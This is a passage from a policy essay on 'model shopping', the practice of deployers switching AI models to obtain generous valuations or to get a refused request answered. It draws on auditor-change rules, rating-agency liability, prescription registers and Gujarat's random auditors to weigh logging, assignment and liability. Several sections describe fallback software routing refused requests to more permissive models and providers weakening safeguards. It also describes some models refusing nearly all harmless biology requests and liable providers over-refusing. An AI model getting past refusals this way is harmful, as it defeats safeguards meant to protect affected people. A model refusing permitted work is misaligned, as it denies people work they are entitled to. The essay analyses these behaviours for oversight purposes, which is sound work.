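Rules on changes of auditor did take effect, so their record is easier to judge. A US public company must report a change within four business days, according to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. It must say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any disagreements. It must also file a letter from the former auditor commenting on this account. A 2007 version of the rule for small companies, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 17 CFR 228.304*, also covered consultations with the new auditor about the opinion it might give, a provision aimed directly at opinion shopping.

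Lennox found that companies shopped anyway, and investors learn little from the reasons companies give for dismissing auditors. Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Sustersic Stevens studied some 1,400 dismissals and found that companies that disclosed a disagreement or another concern raised by the auditor were no more likely than others to restate their accounts later (described in Roddel, 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*).

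The date of the dismissal was more useful. Companies normally sign up an auditor early in the financial year, so a later dismissal means they changed their minds within months. Dismissals after the second quarter raised the chance of a future restatement by roughly 40%. Yet companies that dismissed their auditors late were no more likely to report a dispute.

Some companies also leave out what they are required to report. Ettredge, Johnstone and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Firm Size, Corporate Governance Quality, and Bad News*, studied letters in which SEC staff had objected to incomplete reports of auditor changes. The companies that received them were more likely than companies with complete reports to have disagreed with their auditor, or to have changed auditor without the board's approval. They also had weaker governance but were no smaller, so a shortage of staff does not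 easily explain the omissions. The study covers only omissions that the SEC noticed, and Ettredge and colleagues point out that the missing facts might not otherwise come to light.

Companies can fudge their reason for switching AI models much more easily than the date, so rules should require deployers to disclose which models they ran and when, rather than why they switched. If a lender changed models in the same week that three loans fell through because of low valuations, the dates would be more informative than a statement that it was "improving its technology".

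A regulator can still ask for reasons case by case. Burks and Stevens recommend this, and one example suggests it can work. When the SEC asked Blue Wave Group in 2010 why it had dismissed its auditor, one of the company's complaints was that its main contact at the audit firm was "still in school".

### Would rivals check the work?

On the day it approved the 2009 proposal, the SEC also adopted changes to Rule 17g-5, which relies on other rating agencies instead of investors. When a bank hires an agency to rate a structured deal, the agency must list the deal on a password-protected website, and the bank must use another such website to post the information it gives the agency. Other registered agencies can use that information to publish their own ratings. A bank therefore can't block a rating by withholding the data, and if it presses one agency for a generous rating, another may publish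 a lower one.

Few agencies seem to have taken up the offer. In 2019 an industry group told the SEC that very few had asked for access to deals they hadn't been hired to rate. The group based this on discussions with its members rather than a count, and those members included issuers that have to comply with the rule, so they had a reason to call it useless. But the SEC took the claim seriously enough to tell its staff to evaluate whether the rule was working.

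The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2024) estimates that complying with the rule takes 61,899 hours a year and costs $14.1 million, or about $9,500 for each new deal. Nearly 90% of the hours go to updating information about older deals.

Agencies probably lack interest in unsolicited ratings because nobody pays for them. Producing one would take analysts' time and might annoy a bank whose business the agency wanted. Commenting on a rival's rating takes less time, and SEC staff found some agencies doing that, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*.

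Checking an AI valuation would be far cheaper than rating a bond. A fund testing a lender could take a hundred loans and run the same property details through five other models in an afternoon. It would need a reason to check and the lender's inputs, which a disclosure rule could provide. Rival providers have little reason to check, since they may want the lender's business. Investors who would lose money on inflated valuations have much more reason to, and so do their regulators. The insurance regulators' office did much the same when it compared private ratings with its own assessments.

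### Warning the next supplier

The next supplier is in the best position to stop a shopper. US auditing standards require an auditor, before accepting a new client, to ask the previous auditor about disagreements with management, management's honesty and the reasons for the change. The client has to give permission, and if it refuses, the new auditor must consider what that implies. The new auditor may learn things that the public filing leaves out, but it also wants the client's business. This duty did not stop the distressed US companies that Chung and colleagues studied from finding more lenient auditors.

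Better evidence comes from doctor shopping, in which patients visit several doctors to collect more opioid painkillers than any one of them would prescribe. Nearly every US state has a register that lets doctors see what a patient has already received. Doctors mostly ignored these registers when checking was optional. In Florida, fewer than one in ten had created a login after the first year.

*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) uses insurance claims from 2007 to 2013 to compare states that introduced or strengthened prescription registers with states that didn't. Registers that doctors could ignore had no detectable effect. In the ten states that required doctors to check the register in at least some circumstances, the share of patients with prescriptions from five or more doctors fell by 8%, and the share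 using five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. When New York made checking compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

Doctor shopping fell by only 8% under compulsory checks, and Buchmueller and Carey found no statistically significant fall in opioid poisonings. Patients also got more of their opioids from doctors in other states, whose prescriptions were hard to track through the register at home. A deployer could evade an AI register even more easily by sending its request to a provider in another country or to an open-weight model on its own computers.

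The registers may also have worked partly because checking them was a nuisance. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, found that doctors in Kentucky prescribed less even to patients who had not been taking opioids, whose records would have shown nothing suspicious. The American Economic Association's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Opioids* (2024) attributes most of the fall in prescribing to the bother of checking. Software can check a register in a fraction of a second, so an automatic check for AI models would lose that part of the effect. Requiring a person to review every switch would restore the nuisance but also discourage deployers from switching for good reasons.

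A simpler version of a register would be a warning attached to the request. When fallback software passes a refused request to a second model, it could include the name of the model that refused. The warning's usefulness would depend on the first model. In the biology tests by Weidener and colleagues, Grok 4.20 refused far more requests about dangerous proteins than about harmless ones, while Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything. Suppose one request in ten concerns a very dangerous protein and the rest concern harmless ones. At the refusal rates in those tests, a refusal by Grok would raise the chance that the request is dangerous from 10% to about 75%, while a refusal by Kimi would leave it at about 10%.

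A second model that treated every warning alike would therefore copy the mistakes of the most cautious model in the chain. Its provider would also lose money by heeding the warning, since it gets paid when the model complies with the request. Providers would probably ignore an optional warning for that reason, as most doctors ignored optional registers.

### Four duties for AI

These precedents suggest four duties, each of which would expose something different. In the table, a consequential decision is one that seriously affects someone, such as a decision about a loan, a job or medical treatment.

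| Duty | Who would use the information | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer logs every model run on a consequential decision | Regulators and courts, with a count for investors | Choosing the most convenient of several answers | Attempts made outside the logged software |
| Deployer names the model behind an output | Relying parties | A model that is usually too generous | The models that the deployer rejected |
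| Deployer gives notice that another model refused first | The next provider and the deployer's own auditors | Switching to get past a refusal | Refusals that the software did not recognise |
| Provider gives notice that it has weakened a safeguard | Deployers and the public | Catering | Changes too small to report |

The log matters most for shopping because it is the only one of the four that would reveal rejected valuations. Naming the model is much easier, and would at least let investors test it on homes that have already sold and give the provider a reputation to protect. The disclosure would need to include the version, because successive versions can behave very differently.

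Deployers could easily give notice of a refusal, since fallback software can already record each switch to another model. But those records stay with the deployer, so an applicant whose religion the deployer's fifth model inferred would learn nothing from them.

US government contracts already include the last duty. The GSA's new clause gives a contractor seven calendar days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less truthful (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A draft of the clause also required contractors to give 30 days' warning before changing model providers (Parker Poe, 2026, *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding*).

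The seven-day notice has the advantage of requiring the contractor to report a fact rather than a motive. The government also doesn't have to rely entirely on the contractor's word, because it may run its own automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety. However, the contractor initially decides whether a change is "material", and it may be a reseller that doesn't know what the provider has altered. The notice also goes to the agency that bought the model. If that agency had wanted fewer safeguards all along, the notice would only confirm that it had got them, and the people affected would not be told.

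### What AI laws already require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a log. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that judge whether a person is creditworthy. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when using one of these systems in decisions about them. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Even then, the logs will record only how the chosen system ran, and a lender won't have to list the systems it tried and dropped. A model that values houses rather than judging borrowers may not count as high-risk.

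California and New York have focused on the providers of the most powerful models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This gives some notice of weakened safeguards, but the framework covers catastrophic risks, so the notice would not reveal that a model had become more willing to mislead borrowers. New York's similar law is due to take effect in January 2027.

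In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would require deployers to disclose some uses of AI. A lender, for example, would have to tell loan applicants when an AI system was a substantial factor in its decision, and give reasons if it turned them down. Legislators postponed the law before it could take effect. Applicants who received the notice would know that a model had been involved, but not whether the lender had picked it because others gave less convenient answers.

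### Objections to keeping logs

Logs of consequential decisions would be quite small, though deployers may object that they would be enormous. A lender that ran 100,000 valuations a year through each of five models, and kept 20 kilobytes per output, would store about 10 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. Finding someone to read the logs is harder than storing them. Rule 17g-5 produces a great deal of information that hardly anyone seems to use, so a logging rule should specify who will examine a sample and how often.

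Trade secrets are a more reasonable concern. The GSA's June draft exempted them from its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A list of models, times and valuations reveals almost nothing about how a provider built its model. The lender's instructions may be valuable to a competitor, but investors don't need to see them. If Sangiorgi and Spatt are right that knowing about an attempt is nearly as good as seeing its result, investors could receive just the number of attempts while regulators kept access to the full log.

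The strength of the privacy objection depends on where the information goes. A lender already holds the borrower's income and debts in the loan file, so a log that refers to that file adds little risk. A shared register of refused requests would be much riskier, because one provider could see what a company or a patient had asked another. A warning sent only with the request avoids most of this risk, because the second provider receives the request anyway.

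The hardest objection is that honest testing looks like shopping. If every trial counted against lenders, they would test less, and they might avoid small providers, as the SEC feared issuers would avoid small rating agencies. A rule could reduce this problem by separating tests on homes that have already sold from valuations for live loans. For live loans, the lender would record beforehand how it would combine the valuations, for example by taking the median. That record would make it easier to distinguish a lender that had committed to the median of five valuations from one that based the loan on the highest.

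None of this helps if the lender leaves attempts out of the log. Providers' billing records could expose some omissions, much as a former auditor's letter can contradict a company's account of why the auditor was dismissed. But billing records would not show what an employee tried on a personal account or on an open-weight model running on the lender's own computers. For those attempts, a logging rule has to rely on whistleblowers and on penalties large enough to deter lenders from hiding them.

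## Would rotating or assigning the model stop it?

Rotation and assignment restrict the deployer's choice of model, while a logging rule leaves that choice alone and tries to make it visible. Under a rotation rule, the mortgage lender would have to replace its valuation model after a set period but could choose the new one. Under assignment, a regulator would choose the model or it would be drawn at random. Governments have imposed both rules on auditors, with quite different results.

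### Forcing companies to change auditors

An auditor that has served a company for decades may trust its managers too much and fear losing the fee. Supporters of rotation expect a new auditor to notice what the old one had stopped looking for. Opponents reply that a new auditor will miss errors because it doesn't know the company. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, examined 128 studies. Favourable and unfavourable findings were about equally common until 2015, and favourable ones have been slightly more common since then. The results depended heavily on the country, the method, and whether the rule applied to audit firms or individual partners.

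Rotation weakens one motive for leniency, but only near the end of the relationship. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Sissons and Trombetta, 2014) describes the rule in Italy, where a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. The auditor had a reason to please its client before each renewal decision, but much less reason in its final term, because it could not be renewed again.

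Then the company had to choose a new auditor, which gave it an opportunity to shop. A manager who wants a more lenient auditor normally has to dismiss the present one and explain why. Under a rotation rule, the manager doesn't have to explain the change because the law requires it, and several audit firms compete for the work. Chung and colleagues found that missed failures came mainly from distressed companies that had shopped by hiring a new auditor, and rotation makes every company hire one.

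The European Union has required banks, insurers and listed companies to rotate audit firms since June 2016, when a 2014 reform took effect. A firm may normally serve for ten years and then cannot return for four. Member states can allow 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender, or 24 if it appoints a second firm alongside the first. The rule caps how long a company can keep an auditor, but the company can still switch after a single year.

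Many Dutch companies switched audit firms early because they expected a stricter national law. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld, 2020) found that errors in these companies' accounts for 2012 to 2016 were more likely in the first year with a new audit firm. Audit firms also gave discounts to win large, lucrative clients, which may have made the problem worse. Still, the paper's survey found broad support for rotation, including among auditors.

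Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics' *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), written for the European Commission, concluded that the EU's reform had made auditors more independent but had not increased competition as intended. The reform also limited the other services that auditors could sell to the same client, so the gain in independence can't be attributed to rotation alone. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compared the affected companies with unlisted ones, with the United States, and with Italy, which had required rotation since 1975. It found that the rule did little or nothing to reduce the largest firms' dominance.

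Most companies that had not held regular tenders before the reform paid less afterwards, according to Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics. But if part of that saving came from the kind of discount seen in the Netherlands, some of them may have got a worse first audit.

The United States lets companies keep the same audit firm, but the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must change every five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied this rule in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, using a regulator's confidential data. The data covered 2,385 mandatory changes of lead partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. They found no evidence that audits got worse during a partner's term, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. After a change, audit hours rose while fees fell, so audit firms seem to have absorbed the cost. An earlier version,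 *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found that changes of audit firm and unscheduled changes of partner were more disruptive than scheduled changes of partner.

The EU applied a much narrower rule to rating agencies. Under a 2013 regulation, an agency may rate re-securitisations (securities built from earlier securitised deals, as many CDOs were) from the same originator for only four years, and must then stop for up to four years. Small agencies are exempt. European banks had largely stopped issuing these securities after the financial crisis, so the rule offers almost no evidence about quality or cost. The issuer also still chooses the next agency.

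### Designated auditors in South Korea

South Korea once made companies replace their audit firm every six years. Accounting scandals continued, so the government introduced designated auditors as a last resort, according to Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System*. Under the 2019 system, a company chooses its own auditor for six years, and the regulator appoints one for the next three.

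Researchers disagree about the results. Kim and Kim linked designation to better financial reporting, judging mainly by how far companies had artificially smoothed their earnings. *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, a Korean-language study that compared designated companies with others, also found an improvement. But another, *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, found that audit quality fell on average in the system's first three years, and rose only at companies whose previous auditor had served for about six years or more. A plausible explanation is that a new auditor's unfamiliarity with the company always lowers audit quality, so the change is worthwhile only when it ends a relationship that has gone on too long.

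That reading supports the companies' case against designation. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that they point to improved accounts in the year before designation, when the old auditor knew a successor might be coming. They conclude that replacing auditors is enough, without the regulator choosing them. But South Korea had already tried compulsory replacement, which weakens their argument.

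Designation was probably expensive. The average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2022, according to an industry survey cited in Asia Business Daily's "Excessive Corporate Burden". The same reform set standard audit hours, which would have raised fees even without designation.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. In 2009 each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already required rotation by barring an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average for work that would have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many of them can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

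For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

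The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

| Plants | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 84% of readings as within the limits, while re-checks found 56%. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. The audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where they had been assigned, so the improvement came from the arrangement and not from recruiting more honest auditors.

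The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the fall also depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

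Duflo and colleagues did not test the four parts separately, so nobody can say how much random assignment would have achieved alone. Some evidence suggests that pay mattered. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no such jump elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the audits, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still win more work if plants chose their own auditors.

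Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software assigns the auditors and plants pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports that national rules also provide for random selection, though at the end of 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the system.

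Random assignment has also improved town budgets. In 2011 Italy began replacing auditors appointed by mayors with auditors drawn at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The effect was larger where mayors had probably had the most influence over their auditors, and also where the new auditors had more expertise.

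### Why rotation suits AI models badly

Regulators use rotation to end relationships that have grown too close. A language model doesn't become more favorable to a lender over the years. Its provider does have a fee to protect, and it might try less hard to keep an account it knew it would lose anyway. But most deployers are too small for this to matter, and they would still choose their next provider.

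Rotation would also add work, because the deployer would have to test and connect a new model each time. That testing would give it a legitimate reason to try five candidates and keep the most generous. A fixed timetable would make an unscheduled switch look more suspicious, which might help an investigator, but a lender could still shop on the scheduled date.

Rotation does almost nothing to stop deployers from getting around refusals. The lender that wants a model to guess applicants' religion needs a permissive model only for that task, and fallback software can find one in seconds. Rotation would also force a laboratory to give up a model that reliably separates dangerous requests from harmless ones.

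Supporters of rotation say its main benefit is a fresh look at old work. With AI models, a regulator can get this by running last year's cases through a different model, without making anyone switch.

### Where assignment fits

Assignment makes more sense where other people rely on a model's verdict, such as a house valuation or a damage estimate. It would be a poor way to deal with refusals. Some models refuse nearly all harmless biology requests and others hardly any, so a laboratory's ability to work would depend on which model it happened to be assigned.

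A regulator or an exchange could keep a pool of approved models and draw one for each case. Alternatively, a deployer could commit in advance to a panel of models and a rule for combining their answers, such as taking the median. If the models' house valuations had independent errors of 5%, as assumed earlier, the median of five would have a typical error of 2.7%. That is slightly more than the error of their average, but one wild answer could not move the median far. A lender that wanted investors to trust its figures could make such a commitment without waiting for a regulator.

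However, choosing the panel is another chance to shop. Suppose 20 models differ in how highly they tend to value homes, with a standard deviation of 2%. A lender that tested all 20, committed to the five that gave the highest values and averaged their answers would overvalue homes by about 2.4% without breaking its commitment. To prevent this, someone else could choose the panel, or the lender could choose it using an accuracy test that outsiders can repeat. Researchers have also proposed committing to run an analysis on the next eligible model released, which they can't have tried beforehand.

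The commitment has to cover the instructions as well as the model, because a lender could otherwise shop among instructions. It has to be made before the case arrives and also cover the model's version, its settings and the number of runs.

### An assigned model for insurance claims

Consider a home insurer that uses a model to estimate the cost of storm damage from photographs and an employee's notes. Here the company gains from a low estimate, and the relying party is the homeowner, who needs enough money to mend the roof. (The figures in this example are invented.)

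The insurance regulator tests models on 2,000 old claims with known repair bills and approves the eight whose errors are small and don't favour either side. For each new claim, the insurer files the photographs and notes before software picks one of the eight at random. If the insurer knew the model before filing, it could learn which details lowered that model's estimates and emphasise them. If the model refuses to answer, the software records the refusal and picks another.

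The insurer pays a fixed fee per claim into a fund, which pays the providers. Paying through a fund changes less here than it did in Gujarat, because providers already charge the same for high and low estimates. But the insurer can no longer take its business to a provider whose models give lower estimates, so providers have less reason to give it the estimates it wants.

Independent surveyors then visit a random sample of the houses. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year, and the gap between a model's estimate and the surveyor's figure has a standard deviation of 25% of the repair cost. With 100 visits per model, the regulator would know each model's average error to within about five percentage points. For eight models, the 800 visits would cost $320,000 a year at $400 each, or $32 per claim. This is probably far more than the cost of running the models. The regulator could use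 the results to send more claims to accurate models, much as Gujarat paid accurate auditors more. The surveyors should also check the photographs, because the insurer may still choose which ones the model sees.

A homeowner who thinks the estimate is too low can ask for a surveyor's visit, as can the insurer if it disputes the estimate, and the surveyor's figure binds both sides. Neither side gets a second draw from the pool, because they could then shop by keeping whichever answer they preferred.

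The insurer might still avoid the system by deciding, before any model runs, that the policy doesn't cover the damage. In Gujarat, roughly three in ten plants on the researchers' list filed no audit in a given year under either audit system, and some of them may have had a lot to hide. The surveyors' sample should therefore include claims that the insurer rejected.

### Shared errors, closed pools and worse models

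If all eight models underestimate the cost of slate roofs, neither a draw nor a panel will correct the mistake, and comparing the models won't reveal it because they will agree. In Gujarat, the engineers took their own measurements at the plant instead of asking for a second auditor's opinion, and the surveyors' visits serve the same purpose here. Some verdicts have no such check, such as whether a document complies with a law. For these, assignment can stop a company from picking its answer, but it can't show that the answer is right.

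An approved pool could also protect the providers already in it. They might lobby over the tests, and a slow regulator would leave insurers with outdated models. Discouragingly, the largest audit firms kept their market share when the EU made companies change auditors, but those companies still chose the replacement. With a random draw, a small provider that passed the test could receive as many claims as a large one, which it would struggle to do by selling to insurers directly. The main protections newcomers would need are a published pass mark for the entry test and frequent chances to take it.

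The remaining objection is that assignment stops deployers from choosing a better model. Suppose the assigned valuation models have a typical error of 6%, while a lender free to choose could use five models with typical errors of 5%. If the lender keeps the highest of five independent valuations, its typical error will be 6.7%, which is worse than under assignment. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, its typical error will be only 5.5%, slightly better than under assignment, but its valuations will still be too high on average. An investor with a thousand loans should prefer the assigned models, because their errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out.

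The regulator could recover some of the lost accuracy by drawing the best models more often. The results from the Italian towns suggest this would be worthwhile, since random assignment helped more where the auditors had more expertise. But a lender that keeps its loans for thirty years already wants accurate valuations. Assigning it a model would keep it from looking for a better one and protect almost nobody.

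## Who would have to be liable?

Under liability, deployers can still choose their models, but someone has to pay when the choice harms people who rely on the output. A lender that sells its loans within weeks would no longer escape the cost of inflated valuations if investors could recover their losses from it or from the model's provider.

If deployers alone are liable, shopping becomes riskier for them, and catering should become less profitable for providers. Lenders that had to repay investors would want accurate models, so a provider whose valuations drifted upwards would lose customers. But this works only if lenders expect investors to find out and lenders have the money to repay them. Otherwise lenders will still want generous models, and providers will have no reason of their own to refuse.

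If only the provider is liable, it takes a greater risk when it caters to lenders by giving them the outputs they want. But a lender can still shop among honest providers for the model whose outputs it prefers, or slant its own instructions to the model, which the provider may never read.

A liable provider may also refuse too much, because it gets little of the benefit of a useful answer. Suppose a request is worth $500 to a laboratory and earns the provider 20 cents, and one such request in 100,000 contributes to harm costing $10 million. The expected harm per request is then $100. The provider ought to answer, since the benefit to the laboratory exceeds the expected harm, but it would take on $100 in expected liability to earn 20 cents. It will refuse unless it can charge far more or check who is asking. If checks cut the risk to one in 10 million, the expected harm falls to $1.

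If the developer and the deployer are both liable, the victim can collect from whichever has money, and each company has a reason to watch the other. The drawback is that each may add its own margin of caution.

### How large would the penalty have to be?

Suppose a generous valuation is worth $40,000 to the lender, and regulators discover 5% of such cases. On average, the lender pays 5% of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $800,000 to make shopping unprofitable. If required records raise the chance of discovery to 40%, a penalty just above $100,000 is enough. Both discovery rates are invented, but doubling the rate always halves the penalty needed.

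Ordinary compensation would often be too small to deter shopping. If the inflated valuation costs investors $60,000 and a court orders the lender to repay that amount, the lender expects to pay $3,000 if the chance of detection is 5% and $24,000 if it is 40%. Shopping remains profitable in both cases. Even with good records, the law would have to add a penalty beyond the investors' loss.

Records also help when the deployer is "judgment-proof", meaning it has too little money to pay what it owes. A small mortgage company with $300,000 in assets can't pay an $800,000 penalty. It can lose at most $300,000, so at a 5% detection rate its expected loss is only $15,000. But it could pay a $100,000 penalty, which would be enough at a 40% detection rate.

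### When rating agencies refused to be experts

Under US securities law, an expert who agrees to be named in the document that registers a new security can be liable to investors if the expert's part of it is materially wrong. SEC Rule 436(g) exempted the main rating agencies from this liability. The Dodd-Frank Act ended the exemption in July 2010, so an issuer could no longer put a rating in the document without the agency's consent.

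The agencies refused. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from these documents, which stalled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by Ford car loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. Another SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities to state any minimum rating that a sale depended on, which they could not do without the agencies' consent.

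SEC staff gave way within days, telling Ford's finance company on July 22 that they would not recommend action against issuers that left the ratings out. This relief was initially for six months, but in November they extended it "pending further notice", because the agencies still refused and registered sales would otherwise have stopped (SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010)). The Massachusetts attorney general objected that the SEC was undermining a reform Congress had just passed. The relief was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to withdraw it.

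According to Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010), issuers of ordinary corporate bonds did not get the same relief, but further staff guidance let them continue much as before. The agencies therefore largely avoided this form of liability in both markets.

The agencies could do this because the law made them liable only if they consented, and because issuers could not sell their securities without the agencies. AI providers might try something similar by forbidding lenders to use their models for valuations, but they would have less leverage because lenders could return to specialised valuation programs. A legislator could also avoid giving providers a veto by basing liability on what they supplied and knew, whether or not they consented to the use.

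### Did liability make the judges more accurate?

Other parts of Dodd-Frank did take effect and increased the agencies' legal exposure. Agencies had usually defeated investors' lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions, which the US constitution protects as free speech. Under the new law, investors suing for fraud could get past the early stages by showing that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security. The law also made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies.

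Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after July 2010. After adjusting for the condition of the issuers and the economy, they found that the odds of a bond having a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high afterwards. The odds of a false warning (a speculative rating on a bond that did not default within a year) were 1.84 times as high.

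Investors also paid less attention to downgrades. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. The bond market's reaction to upgrades did not change.

The weaker reaction to downgrades is better evidence that liability did harm than the lower ratings or the false warnings. If agencies had become more careful, investors should have learned more from a downgrade than before, but they seem to have learned less. The lower ratings alone do not show harm, because earlier ratings may have been too generous. The measure of false warnings is crude, because most speculative bonds survive any given year.

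Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. An agency may be sued if it gives a good rating to a company that then defaults, but nobody sues over a poor rating for a company that survives. An agency can protect itself by lowering ratings, whatever its analysts believe. The agencies became most cautious in industries where Fitch had the smallest market share, and where Moody's and S&P presumably had the most future business to protect. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold.

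Liability might affect AI providers just as unevenly. If established providers respond by making their models refuse more, while newcomers with little to lose change nothing, models will differ more and deployers will gain more from shopping among them.

Over-cautious ratings also hurt borrowers. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that after the reform, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar unrated companies. But the reform may also have reduced shopping. *The Game Changer* reports that companies near the boundary between investment grade and junk became less likely to buy a third rating, typically from Fitch, to support a new bond. Dodd-Frank also told regulators to rely less on ratings, so liability may not be the only cause of these changes.

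Evidence on auditors comes from a case where liability fell. In 1995, Congress made investors' lawsuits harder to bring and limited many defendants to paying their own share of a loss. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan found in 2001 that, after that, auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that later went bankrupt. So the threat of lawsuits seems to make auditors give more warnings, including some that investors need. But the warnings may not be more accurate overall, since some of the extra ones may be false alarms.

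A lender liable only for high valuations might shop for a model that gives low ones, and borrowers would get smaller loans than their homes justify. Regulators could discourage this by penalizing errors in both directions where a later sale or a surveyor can reveal the true figure. This remedy is much harder to apply to refusals, because a refused request usually leaves no measurable loss for anyone to claim.

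### The Australian councils that sued S&P

In 2006, local councils in New South Wales bought complex securities called Rembrandt notes. The bank ABN Amro had created them, S&P had rated them AAA, and a company called Local Government Financial Services (LGFS) sold them to the councils. In less than two years, the councils lost more than 90% of the A$17 million they had invested, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014).

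Thirteen councils sued and won in 2012, and an appeal court upheld the result in 2014. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* says this was believed to be the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct. S&P had assumed the notes were much less volatile than they were. ABN Amro had improperly influenced S&P and given it false information, then used a rating it knew was unjustified.

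The court held that S&P owed a duty of care to everyone who invested in the notes, even though S&P did not know which councils would buy them. S&P knew that investors would rely on its rating, and the councils could not check it. According to CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*, such a duty would be much harder to establish for investors who could assess the risk themselves. Lawyers expected the case to matter in other common-law countries but not in the United States (*S&P court loss in Australia unlikely to spark rival claims*).

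The way a court divides liability can determine whether a victim is fully compensated when one defendant can't pay. Under the original orders, Bathurst council could claim its whole loss of about A$933,000 from LGFS, but only a third of it from S&P and a third from ABN Amro (Federal Court of Australia's *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 6)* (2013)). If LGFS had gone bankrupt without insurance, the council would have lost a third of its compensation. The appeal court instead made all three jointly and severally liable, so the councils could collect the full amount from any of them (Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment*).

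A company that sells a specialised valuation model to mortgage lenders is somewhat like S&P, because it knows what the figures are for and that investors may rely on them. The provider of a general-purpose model often knows neither. The lender resembles ABN Amro if it passes on a valuation it has reason to think is too high. Courts that followed this reasoning would therefore probably hold the lender and the specialised supplier liable much more readily than a general-purpose provider.

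### What the law now says about AI

The EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover products first sold or put into use from December 9, 2026. The directive counts software as a product, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and online software services among the things it covers. A person harmed by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

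The directive would do little about most shopping among models for verdicts, because it covers only death and injury, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. It would not cover a borrower who pays too much for a loan or investors who relied on an inflated valuation, because they have lost only money. The directive could help a person with diabetes who became ill after an AI sales assistant promoted a supplement as an alternative to insulin.

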